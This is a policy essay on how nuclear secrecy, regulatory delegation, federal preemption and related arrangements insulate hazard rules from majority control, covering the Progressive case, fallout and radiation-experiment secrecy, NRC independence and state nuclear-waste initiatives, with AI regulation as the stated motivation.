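# Nuclear and Biological Hazard Rules as Precedents for Insulating AI Limits from Majority Control

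## How a rule is placed beyond majority control

In a democracy, voters elect a legislature that can change most laws, and a later majority can reverse a change that goes badly. Governments have often treated nuclear and biological hazards differently. They have classified information about weapons, given safety decisions to specialist agencies, stopped states and towns from setting their own standards, and signed treaties that no single parliament can rewrite. Arrangements like these are called insulation because they make a rule hard for voters or an ordinary legislative majority to change.

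Should a majority be able to relax a rule that prevents a mistake that could kill millions of people? Sterre van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* cites an estimate that current American nuclear war plans would kill about 90 million people within three hours. Voters can repeal a tax they misjudged, but if they misjudge a hazard of that size, they may not get another election in which to correct the mistake. However, a rule that voters can't change stays in place even when it is mistaken, and the people who administer it may stay too. (The political scientist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for rule by a minority held to be better qualified than the public.) The nuclear and biological precedents are relevant to AI because some people now call for an AI agency modeled on those for atomic energy, or for limits on AI that an election could not loosen.

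### Insulation and mere staying power

A rule can last for decades without insulation from majority control. Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give the example of laws against homicide, which may endure simply because most people still want them. They look for a special obstacle that makes it harder for a present majority to get the law it wants, rather than for durability alone.

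They describe two ways to measure the obstacle to changing a rule. The first compares changing the rule with an easier way of making law. Amending the US Constitution, for example, takes supermajorities, while passing a statute, at least on paper, does not. The second compares undoing a rule with making it, so a law counts as entrenched if it passed by a simple majority but needs two-thirds for repeal. The two measures can give different results. The Constitution is hard to amend, but it also needed supermajorities to come into force, so it may not count as entrenched by the second measure.

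Levinson and Sachs use "entrenchment" for all such obstacles, but the word is more useful for a narrower form of insulation, in which changing a rule requires something an ordinary law does not, such as a supermajority or other states' consent. Richard Albert's *Constitutional Handcuffs* (2017) ranks degrees of this narrower form from provisional to permanent. Much of the insulation around nuclear and biological hazards is looser and includes no clause against repeal. Levinson and Sachs point out that such functional arrangements can have the same effect as formal ones, and that courts are far less suspicious of them.

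Binding future majorities can be justified as precommitment, in which a society protects a policy it values from a later shortsighted decision and gains some stability. The usual objection is that this lets a past majority rule the present one and locks in outdated policy. Both arguments are stronger when the hazard is catastrophic, because one bad vote could do far more harm than usual, and because the science may change quickly and make a once-sensible rule useless or harmful.

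### Five ways to insulate a rule

Secrecy keeps voters from learning enough to object. The United States treated information about building nuclear weapons as "born secret", classified from the moment it existed, whoever produced it. Delegation hands decisions under a law to an agency or expert body, as when Congress gave reactor licensing and safety standards to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. Under preemption, US federal law displaces state or local law, so a state whose voters want tighter radiation limits at a nuclear power plant cannot impose them. Treaty commitment ties a rule to other countries, so a parliament that regrets its country's promises under the Biological Weapons Convention cannot amend the text alone. For-cause removal protection lets a president dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. American law gave the nuclear commissioners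 this protection for half a century.

Governments can combine these methods. Levinson and Sachs describe the Basel Accords, in which the US Federal Reserve and other central banks agreed on how much capital banks must hold. A body already shielded from elections made the decision, and an international agreement then made it harder to undo. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also combined delegated power, protected members, and safety standards that displaced state law.

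Levinson and Sachs argue that moving a decision to another body insulates it only if the legislature would find the power harder to take back than to give, a condition they think people often overlook. Otherwise, an annoyed majority can take the decision back.

### Insulated from whom?

A rule can be protected from one institution but still open to change by another, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows. Congress created it after a widely perceived failure of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) recounts that Congress left promotion under the president's control and gave licensing and safety standards to the independent commission. This kept safety decisions at some distance from the president and from electoral pressure, but Congress could still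 rewrite the commission's statute, and it changed the commission's mission in 2024.

In June 2025 President Trump fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to existing law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 to strike down the removal protection of Federal Trade Commission members and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported it.

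The decision strictly concerned the trade commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar provisions elsewhere as being on "precarious legal footing", while The Regulatory Review treats the nuclear commission's independence as gone. The blunter reading looks right. The Court counted issuing binding rules for private parties as executive power, and the nuclear commission does that routinely. (The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a companion case, because of what the Court called its distinct historical tradition.)

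The Court's argument rests on majority control. Officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people, so an official whom the president can't fire escapes the voters' control. The Court added that agencies freed from the president often become more subservient to Congress. That is a fair warning about insulation in general, since shutting out one overseer can strengthen another. But voters also elect Congress, which chose in 1974 to keep reactor safety away from the president, so an appeal to the voters doesn't settle which elected branch should prevail.

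The commission is exposed to pressure from the president, but its statute still requires it to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and courts can overturn a licence that falls short. The Regulatory Review predicts that accidents will become more likely unless the commission, the industry, insurers and Congress compensate. That forecast, made a month after the ruling, rests on reasoning about institutions, and there is no accident record under the new arrangement to test it against.

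Congress could respond with new forms of insulation, such as the quorum rules and supermajority votes inside commissions that the Congressional Research Service mentions. These would often require the agreement of a member from the minority party, and would slow decisions somewhat. Taking back delegated power altogether may be harder. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that a president would probably veto a bill shrinking his own regulatory power, so Congress might need enough votes to override him. Delegated power can thus become nearly entrenched even if no one wrote a supermajority rule to protect it.

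The president alone can order the launch of American nuclear weapons, and Congress, the courts and voters have no part in the decision. Secrecy also tends to favor the executive, which usually decides what to classify. Federal preemption prevents state majorities from changing a rule, but a national majority still can. No single country's legislature can rewrite a treaty, although its government may still be able to withdraw.

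### The right to rule and the belief in it

Insulation describes who can change a rule, while legitimacy concerns whether the rule has any claim on people. Legitimacy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it does. They were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but the distinction applies equally well to a safety agency or a secrecy law. Officials might enjoy broad trust only because the public doesn't know what they have done, and a well-run regulator might lose the public's confidence after an accident it could not have prevented.

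The belief-based sense of legitimacy goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also covers critics who think the two senses shouldn't be separated so sharply. One of them, David Beetham, holds that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs could justify it, not merely when they accept it. By that standard, trust that would collapse if the files were opened does little to make power legitimate.

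Insulated rules probably depend more on legitimacy than ordinary ones do, because people who dislike them cannot count on the next election to change them and need another reason to put up with them. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason. Their example is a club member who follows a rule, whatever he thinks of it, because he agreed to follow the club's rules. They do not think the consent of states is enough to make an international body legitimate, because many states are undemocratic. They also think it unrealistic to hold such bodies to the democratic standards that people apply to states. They ask instead that outsiders be able to challenge an institution and help revise its goals, but secrecy makes this very hard.

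The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a state must provide security and then justify how it does so. A government that points only to the catastrophe it is preventing has met only the first requirement.

### What nuclear weapons do to democratic control

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of a hazard that the public does not control. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) examines how much of this lack of control is unavoidable. She defines democracy by procedure, meaning that citizens must be able to control decisions, whatever they decide. In the representative mode, citizens choose officials and can remove them. In the pluralist mode, organisations such as parties and labour unions press the interests of groups of citizens. In the participatory mode, citizens take part directly, for example through referendums or citizens' assemblies. All these modes require political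 freedom, political equality and enough information to judge. Citizens can exercise control by agreeing to a policy in advance or by holding someone accountable afterwards.

Advance agreement conflicts with giving one leader the authority to launch. That arrangement is usually defended on the grounds that missiles can arrive within minutes, but van Buuren argues that speed matters only for retaliation. In 1985, for example, the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if the Soviets attacked Europe. Retaliation can't save a small country that the first strike has already destroyed. It may still deter an attack, but a threat can deter without being certain, and surviving submarines could retaliate days or weeks later. The remaining fear is that a strike on the capital would kill every elected person able to order retaliation. A state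 that insists on near-certain retaliation must then choose between a hurried decision by one elected leader and a later one by unelected officers. Alternatively, a state could accept less certainty, as India has by planning for delayed retaliation.

Van Buuren makes a similar argument about secrecy. Leaders who want to deter an enemy have to sound willing to fire even if they never would, so voters can't tell who is bluffing and can't choose between leaders on that basis. Afterwards, voters lack the facts to hold leaders accountable. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified, and officials have used secrecy to understate costs and deny accidents. Nobody can observe how much secrecy deterrence needs, and a state that fears annihilation has strong reason to assume it needs a lot. She thinks a state could relax that assumption, rely on the mere existence of its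 weapons to deter, and publish most of what voters need to know about costs, risks and history.

Van Buuren considers other limits inherent in the weapons. Citizens can obstruct a conventional war by refusing to enlist or disrupting production, but a nuclear exchange needs very few people and moves too fast for anyone to withdraw consent. It may leave no parliament, court or electorate to hold a leader to account. Its effects also cross borders. She estimates that if every American and Russian voted on nuclear war, only about 6% of humanity would have a say. She concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, though states could make nuclear policy significantly more democratic than it is.

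She accepts, for the sake of argument, that deterrence works and is worth its risks. Her argument is also about the use of a weapon, which limits how far it applies to other rules. Nobody has to settle a reactor standard or a list of controlled pathogens in minutes, and a legislature will normally survive a bad decision about either. Insulating rules like these needs a different defence, probably that majorities would choose badly or that the relevant information is too dangerous to share. The point about borders does still apply, but it is a problem for both majority control and insulation, because a national majority or a national agency that relaxes a rule on a dangerous pathogen exposes foreigners who had no vote.

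### Five questions for every case

A classified weapons design and a treaty on germ warfare have little in common on the surface. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. Who made the rule? A legislature that binds itself in public has a better claim to speak for voters than a few officials acting in private.
2. Who can lawfully change it? The answer may be a legislature, a president, an agency or a group of foreign governments, and it shows whom the insulation actually shuts out.
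3. Who changed it in practice? Hanson lost his seat a year before the Supreme Court altered the law that was supposed to protect it.
4. Which way did public pressure push? The case for insulation usually assumes that voters would loosen a safeguard. Where they wanted a stricter one, insulation may have protected a lax rule.
5. How did failures become known? Inspectors, courts, journalists and leakers can all expose a failure while there is still time to correct it. An archive that opens after 57 years mostly helps historians.

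## Secrecy of nuclear weapons information in the United States

The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons information is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes them as the only American statutes to have set up a program for restricting information.

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists in the United States, who agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on nuclear fission because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The government then imposed far tighter controls on the Manhattan Project, its wartime program to build the bomb. After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep.

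Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. His committee dropped that distinction and grew more cautious as news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the senators changed the title of the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Congress made this choice in public and by ordinary votes, so the rule has a stronger democratic basis than most secrecy does. But McMahon's committee warned that other nations would discover the same science, so secrecy would protect less over time.

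### What the law covers

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. The definition doesn't mention who produced the data, so it could cover a private citizen's idea, or perhaps something an AI model writes. The Act doesn't use the phrase "born secret".

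The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section sets penalties that depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. Congress removed the death penalty for this offense in 1969. Someone who had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect faces up to ten years and a $50,000 fine. The government can also ask a court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure. Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that possession alone was not a crime, so a private inventor could apparently develop secret information and keep it, but not share it.

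### Who can lift the secrecy

The Energy Department inherited the power to declassify from the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* subchapter, it must release data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter, requiring that publication not adversely affect security at all. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

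Other national security secrets are classified under executive orders. Information becomes classified only after an official decides that it meets the order's criteria, and a president can replace the order, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 and Jimmy Carter in 1978. Carter's order also generally barred officials from classifying private research that didn't draw on government secrets, but it expressly left the Atomic Energy Act's requirements in place.

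A new president can rewrite the rules for ordinary classified information without Congress, but needs an Act of Congress to narrow the definition of Restricted Data. In 1992 Congress let the president publish data about the nuclear stockpile if the former Soviet states agreed to do the same, but it took that power back two years later.

Congress restated another limit on the executive in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires the energy secretary to ensure that any document containing national security information is checked for Restricted Data before the department releases or declassifies it. The secretary also may not carry out automatic declassification under Executive Order 13526 if it could release documents containing Restricted Data. Congress first passed a version of this rule in 1996, and the new section matches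 the U.S. Code's earlier one word for word.

An ordinary majority could repeal this whole system, so it is not entrenched. Its insulation comes mostly from the default that information stays secret until an official acts, because voters can't easily demand the release of something they have never heard of. The House bill for the 1954 Act had a clause that would have ended the secrecy of each item after three years unless the commission made a specific finding that it should continue, but Congress left the clause out of the Act.

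Critics continued to attack the secrecy default during the 1950s. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of the New York bar, proposed that atomic data be "born free" except in categories that Congress named or where the commission found positive reasons for secrecy. In 1956 an official panel on peaceful uses recommended limiting the doctrine to weapons. The commission, which ran the secrecy system and was now its main defender, replied that its existing principles hadn't interfered with civilian nuclear power. It also made the fair point that the change would take decisions away from a civilian agency and give the military more control over what stayed secret.

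### From government files to private ideas

Congress hadn't clearly decided whether the doctrine applied to people with no connection to the government. The attorney general told the commission in 1947 that the doctrine probably did apply to them, but suggested an amendment to remove the doubt. The commission passed his letter to its oversight committee in Congress, but the committee did nothing.

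For years the commission avoided the problem by making companies accept its secrecy rules in exchange for access to its data. It also relied on cooperation. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Quist reports that the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

Private firms began to study ways of enriching uranium, and from 1964 the commission's staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, to control what they discovered on their own. The commission showed the draft privately to an industry group before it showed the public. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that the Act authorized the regulation, and when the commission published a version in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile". The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule would censor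 speech in advance. After several rewrites, the commission abandoned the regulation in 1969 and went back to negotiating contracts.

The commission failed to write a rule that survived public comment, but it never gave up its claim to control private ideas. It kept the broad reading of the Act that the rule would have relied on, and nobody asked a court to rule on that reading until 1979.

### The *Progressive* case

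In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and worked from published material and interviews. He wanted to show that the government's secrecy gave people a false sense of security. A copy went to the Energy Department for an accuracy check. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the editors decided to print the whole article.

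In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the Justice Department obtained a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. Judge Robert Warren wrote that, as far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

The defendants said that any diligent reader could find the material in the article, but Bethe, now a witness for the government, swore that the published literature didn't reveal the article's concepts. Warren agreed that some of them were missing from the public record. He added that it takes skill to recognize which scattered facts matter, so an article could reveal something new even if many of its parts were already public.

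Warren didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build the bomb sooner. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years (by his count) after the first American test, and he thought even a delay could matter.

The Supreme Court had refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered them. He relied instead on a 1931 decision that left room for censoring reports of troop movements in wartime. He thought technical details of the hydrogen bomb were comparable, and he saw no plausible reason why the public needed them to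 debate nuclear policy.

Warren's last argument was that the risks were unequal. He called this a "disparity of risk", because a wrongful ban on the article could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear annihilation, which nobody could correct. People use the same argument from irreversible harm to insulate other rules, and it has the same weakness here, since it can justify censoring almost anything that might slightly raise the chance of a nuclear war. Justice William Brennan had tried to prevent this in the Pentagon Papers case by requiring proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause the disaster. Warren's finding fell far short of that standard, since he found only that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster.

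Warren was also too quick to dismiss the public's need for the details. Morland argued that a reporter without scientific training could work out the supposed secret, and that's hard to prove without showing the result.

The injunction held for less than six months. The Supreme Court refused to order a faster appeal. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing substantially the same information as Morland's article. The government got a court order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin published the letter the next day, September 16. A day later the Justice Department announced that it would stop trying to block publication. On October 1 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) without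 ruling on the legal questions, and The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. It can only be weak precedent, because it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed. Warren also didn't expressly rule on the born-secret doctrine. He held that the statute was neither vague nor overbroad as applied to the article, and this holding at most implies that he accepted the doctrine.

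### Congress takes a look

The *Progressive* case prompted hearings in 1980, but the House Committee on Government Operations made no formal findings on the case or the born-secret doctrine. The Justice and Energy departments had refused to answer many questions while the case and a possible criminal inquiry were open. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the sealed court record, but the committee had not received the documents by its deadline. It said only that its inquiry had "cast doubt" on the fitness and fairness of classification practices.

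Under Energy Department rules, weapons experts could not confirm or deny the accuracy of published designs, yet the government had filed public statements from the defense secretary and another expert that confirmed Morland's account. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this in a letter to a senator. The Energy Department classified the letter, then declassified it the day before the hearing on the case.

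The department told the committee that proliferation and terrorism made the doctrine as vital as ever, and that the Act had worked, since two courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the information had come out anyway. He asked a department lawyer whether the threat of prosecution was now the department's main tool, and the lawyer said this might "very well be true".

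McCloskey added to the report his view that the government was using an unclear law to frighten its own scientists. He introduced a bill to exempt lawfully published information and to punish private citizens only if they meant to cause harm. The second reform never took effect, as the "reason to believe" offense is still in the U.S. Code. The government prosecuted no one over the affair, but the magazine's side had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs, which might make another small publisher hesitate.

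### What people weren't told

Secrecy about what the American nuclear program was doing to people did the most damage to public trust. The *Progressive* case, by contrast, was about secrets that might help a foreign government.

In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was far more powerful than its designers expected, and fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that the evacuated islanders were well and had no burns, but many of them developed burns soon afterwards. The boat's crew came home sick, and one of them died that September. Japanese press coverage made it impossible to treat the accident as minor.

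The commission published a report on fallout in 1955 but kept reassuring people who lived near its Nevada test site. Outside scientists began collecting their own evidence. A citizens' committee in St. Louis started gathering children's baby teeth in 1958, and in 1961 its researchers reported rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Their work required no security clearance. Public alarm was one of several reasons for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up atmospheric testing. The Senate approved it 80 to 19. In this case, the public pushed for a stricter rule than the officials who held the secret data had wanted.

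Some secrecy about fallout had a military purpose, because a rival can learn about a bomb by analyzing its debris, but that doesn't explain why families in Utah couldn't get a frank warning about their own exposure. When ranchers sued over thousands of sheep that died after tests in 1953, a federal judge ruled against them. In 1982 the same judge decided that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court disagreed and restored the original result. In 1984 another judge found the government negligent toward people who lived downwind of the tests. An appeals court overturned that ruling too, holding that the law protects the government's policy choices from such claims.

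In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), local groups wanted the Navy to publish a study of the environmental risks of storage bunkers it had built on Oahu, which could hold nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court refused to order publication. The Navy didn't have to say whether it planned to keep nuclear weapons there, because that information was properly classified under an executive order. Without it, no court could tell whether the Navy had broken environmental law. If the Navy did plan to store the weapons, it still had to prepare a study for internal use.

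Keeping the location of nuclear weapons secret plausibly protects the public, including people who live nearby, by making the weapons harder to attack or steal. Nothing in the case showed that the Navy was concealing an injury. But the secrecy also kept the neighbors from learning what risk they faced, and it left the Navy to check its own compliance.

The human radiation experiments are much harder to defend. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it, mostly without telling them what it was. Under a 1947 commission memo, officials had to keep human experiments secret if disclosure "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". That reason has nothing to do with a foreign enemy, and the commission was starting to open medical research to unclassified work at about that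 time.

The experiments became a national scandal only in 1993, when Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune* and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began opening the files. A presidential advisory committee later counted nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. It judged that most had used small tracer doses that probably did no harm, but found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. President Bill Clinton apologized in 1995. O'Leary's openness probably won back some trust, but most of the patients had died without learning what doctors had done to them.

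Congress had already acted on the bomb tests with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which apologized to people downwind of the Nevada site and to uranium miners, and offered them fixed payments if they had certain diseases. Claimants didn't have to prove that radiation had caused their illness, which would have been nearly impossible decades later. The program lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 in a large tax and spending law, which raised the payment for downwinders from $50,000 to $100,000 and extended the program to people in New Mexico exposed to the first atomic test. The law also added residents near certain sites contaminated by nuclear waste in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska.

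The families affected by the July 1945 test in New Mexico waited almost exactly 80 years for a remedy. Secrecy contributed to the delay, as did Congress's concerns about cost and doubts about who had been harmed. The Army told local people at the time that an ammunition dump had exploded. That story protected the bomb project until the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later, and after that it mainly protected the government. An elected legislature eventually provided the remedy, under pressure from the people affected.

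### The secrets worth keeping

Many critics of the system agreed that some weapons information needed protection, but they objected to how much else the born-secret doctrine covered. Ruebhausen would have let Congress keep data on making and using weapons secret, the 1956 panel wanted to limit the doctrine to weapons, and McCloskey worried about terrorists with hydrogen bombs.

The physicists' self-censorship in 1940 is probably the best evidence that secrecy can work. One paper they withheld showed that graphite would be useful in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties incorrectly, gave up on it, and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. Quist thinks their program might have gone quite differently if they had read the American result. But the censorship also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American work on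 fission had vanished from the journals, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

The defenders can also point to a more recent problem. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reports that Energy Secretary Steven Chu warned Congress in 2011 about sensitive design information that officials had moved out of the strictest category. He thought it no longer had enough protection, but the law didn't let him move it back. Congress changed the law in 2013 to allow this with the Defense Department's agreement. The request concerned only information that was already classified, so Congress could grant it without extending secrecy to anybody's private work.

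No public record links any country's hydrogen bomb to Morland's article, though a government that had benefited from it would be unlikely to say so. Even if Warren was right about the danger, the harms that officials concealed from downwinders and hospital patients had little to do with bomb design. A much narrower law could have kept the designs secret and still let those people know what had happened to them.

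The Energy Department moved some way toward such a law in 1998. It listed 14 subjects that officials should presume unclassified and six that they should presume classified, and told officials to declassify information when they had significant doubt that it needed protection. It also required the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally, in writing, before the department treated privately produced information as Restricted Data. The department first used this procedure in 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. But it made these changes by regulation, and Congress left the sweeping definition in place. Quist doubts that the Act allows officials to resolve uncertainty in favor of openness.

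## Who decides on nuclear hazards within the United States

The Atomic Energy Act also put nuclear materials under national control, which left each state's voters with little say over how safely companies ran its reactors or how much radioactive waste came in. In 1974 Congress further insulated reactor safety from majority control by assigning it to commissioners whom the president could not easily fire. Federal courts have defended national control against state voters for half a century, but the commissioners have largely lost their independence from the president since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

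### Who sets a radiation limit

In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material, the plutonium and uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors, but only with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1959 Congress let states take over regulation of less hazardous materials, such as radioactive sources in hospitals, by agreement with the commission. The commission kept control of reactors and of any waste disposal it thought too dangerous to leave to a state.

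The Act didn't plainly forbid states to set stricter radiation limits of their own, so Minnesota's pollution agency gave a new power plant a permit with limits on radioactive releases far below the commission's. The plant's owner sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that only the commission could set such limits. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1972. By then the commission, criticized by scientists as well as by Minnesota, had itself proposed much stricter guidelines, which gave the state a good part of what it had wanted.

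### California's vote and the economic exception

California's voters considered a more drastic measure, Proposition 15, in June 1976. It would have stopped new nuclear plants and made existing ones cut their output unless the industry lost its limited liability for accidents. Within five years, two-thirds of each house of the legislature would also have had to confirm that reactor safety systems worked and that the plants could dispose of their waste safely. This was a form of entrenchment, since just over a third of either house could have gradually closed the state's reactors by withholding its votes.

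California voters rejected Proposition 15 by two to one, and in November voters in six more states, including Washington, rejected similar proposals. Utilities and reactor builders spent heavily against the California measure, which may have moved some votes but hardly explains such a wide margin. The result is evidence against the view that the public always panics about radiation, although the vote came three years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

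The California legislature had also given moderate voters an alternative. Days before the election, it passed a law barring new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The Court said the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", except for limited powers it had ceded to the states, but that states could still decide economic matters, such as whether they needed more electricity, what sort of plant should supply it and what customers should pay.

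California's lawyers said the law was about money. If spent fuel had nowhere to go, it would pile up at the plants and might force them to shut down, and customers would have to pay for replacement power. The Court accepted this explanation and did not look for a hidden motive, since legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought a state should be free to refuse a reactor even if its reason was fear of an accident.

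Under this rule a state may refuse a reactor, but it can't require one it accepts to run more safely. This makes some sense, because a design that had to satisfy fifty different safety codes might never get built. But the rule also rewards legislators who present fear of radiation as concern about electricity bills. The federal government still has no permanent repository for spent fuel, and nobody has started building a nuclear power plant in California since the law passed. California voters refused to stop nuclear power in 1976, but their legislature's law has had roughly that effect.

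State law can still influence safety indirectly. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a jury could award punitive damages under state law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker, Karen Silkwood. A large award gives a company a reason to change its safety practices, but the majority thought Congress had accepted that influence.

### Washington State's two waste initiatives

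Washington's voters had more experience with nuclear waste than most. The Hanford reservation, in the state's southeast, made plutonium for the wartime bomb program and later became one of the country's largest storage sites for radioactive waste. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Manning* (2008), it held over 53 million gallons of waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. At least a million gallons of highly radioactive waste had leaked into the environment, and much of the rest sat in tanks built in the 1940s to last 20 years.

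A private company also ran a dump at Hanford for low-level waste from across the country, one of three such commercial sites then operating. In 1979 Governor Dixy Lee Ray, who had once chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, temporarily shut it because trucks kept arriving with badly packed loads. The next year Washington voters approved Initiative 383 by about three to one. It banned storing radioactive waste from outside the state, or transporting it to a storage site in the state, with an exception for medical waste.

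Judge Robert McNichols of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington struck the measure down in *Washington State Bldg. & Const. v. Spellman* (1981). The state's lawyers could not assure him that the ban excluded federal waste, and a state can't regulate the federal government without Congress's permission. He also found that Congress had kept control of radioactive waste except where it expressly gave states authority, and that it had never let a single state close its border to that waste.

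McNichols also relied on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which prevents states from discriminating against trade with other states. The initiative let Washington's own nuclear industry keep using the site and let waste from elsewhere pass through on the way to another state. If buried waste was dangerous, its state of origin shouldn't have mattered. The site had taken about 27 percent of the country's commercial low-level waste in 1980, and South Carolina was already cutting back how much its larger site would accept. A ban would therefore have shifted the disposal problem to people who had no vote in Washington.

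The judge added that courts should be especially wary of safety laws passed by initiative, because legislatures normally deliberate more and work in more detail. Although that is a fair reason to read an initiative carefully, it is a poor reason to give a large majority of voters less credit than their representatives. His better argument was that the state had offered no proof that properly handled waste endangered its citizens, and its own health department had found no serious exposure among workers. An appeals court upheld his decision in 1982.

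Seven weeks after the vote, Congress gave the states another way to keep waste out. It passed a law that encouraged groups of states to share disposal sites and let them exclude waste from other states starting in 1986, if Congress approved their compact. Congress later postponed that date, and Washington and its neighbors have kept out most other states' commercial waste since 1993. The voters got much of what they had asked for about twelve years later than they wanted, after the rest of the country had agreed to it through Congress.

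Nearly 70 percent of voters approved Initiative 297 in November 2004, this time mainly targeting the federal government's own waste. The measure barred a site from importing more mixed waste, which has both radioactive and chemically hazardous components, until the whole site complied with state and federal cleanup laws. It also ordered state officials to investigate waste in unlined trenches and allowed citizens to sue to enforce it. The federal government obtained a court order against the measure the day before it took effect.

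State officials tried to save the measure by reading it narrowly. Both sides agreed that it would survive if it covered only material that state law could already regulate, so the federal trial court asked the Washington Supreme Court what "mixed waste" meant. The state court gave the definition its plain meaning, which was much broader, leaving the measure unlikely to survive.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2008 that federal law displaced the entire measure. The voters had plainly meant to regulate radiation for safety, since the initiative's statement of policy cited accidents that release radiation and radioactive substances that cause cancer. The measure would also have directly affected the Energy Department's nationwide waste plans, because Hanford was the only federal site that could dispose of other sites' mixed low-level waste. The judges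 called the voters' wishes understandable but declined to rewrite the law to save its valid parts. Washington's voters lost because they were open about their fear of radiation, whereas California's legislators had won after giving an economic reason for their law.

Federal control is harder to defend in this case than it was in 1981. Voters in Washington State wanted the federal government to clean up its spills before it brought in more waste. The federal department whose plans prevailed over theirs also owned the waste, and the state's ecology department said that the federal department and its contractors had been cited many times for breaking waste laws. But the waste has to go somewhere, and if every state could refuse it, some of the most dangerous waste might stay where it was least safe.

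Washington State gained more from lawsuits than from the vote. In a 2006 settlement, the Energy Department agreed to pause most shipments of waste from other sites to Hanford until it finished a new environmental review, and later extended the pause.

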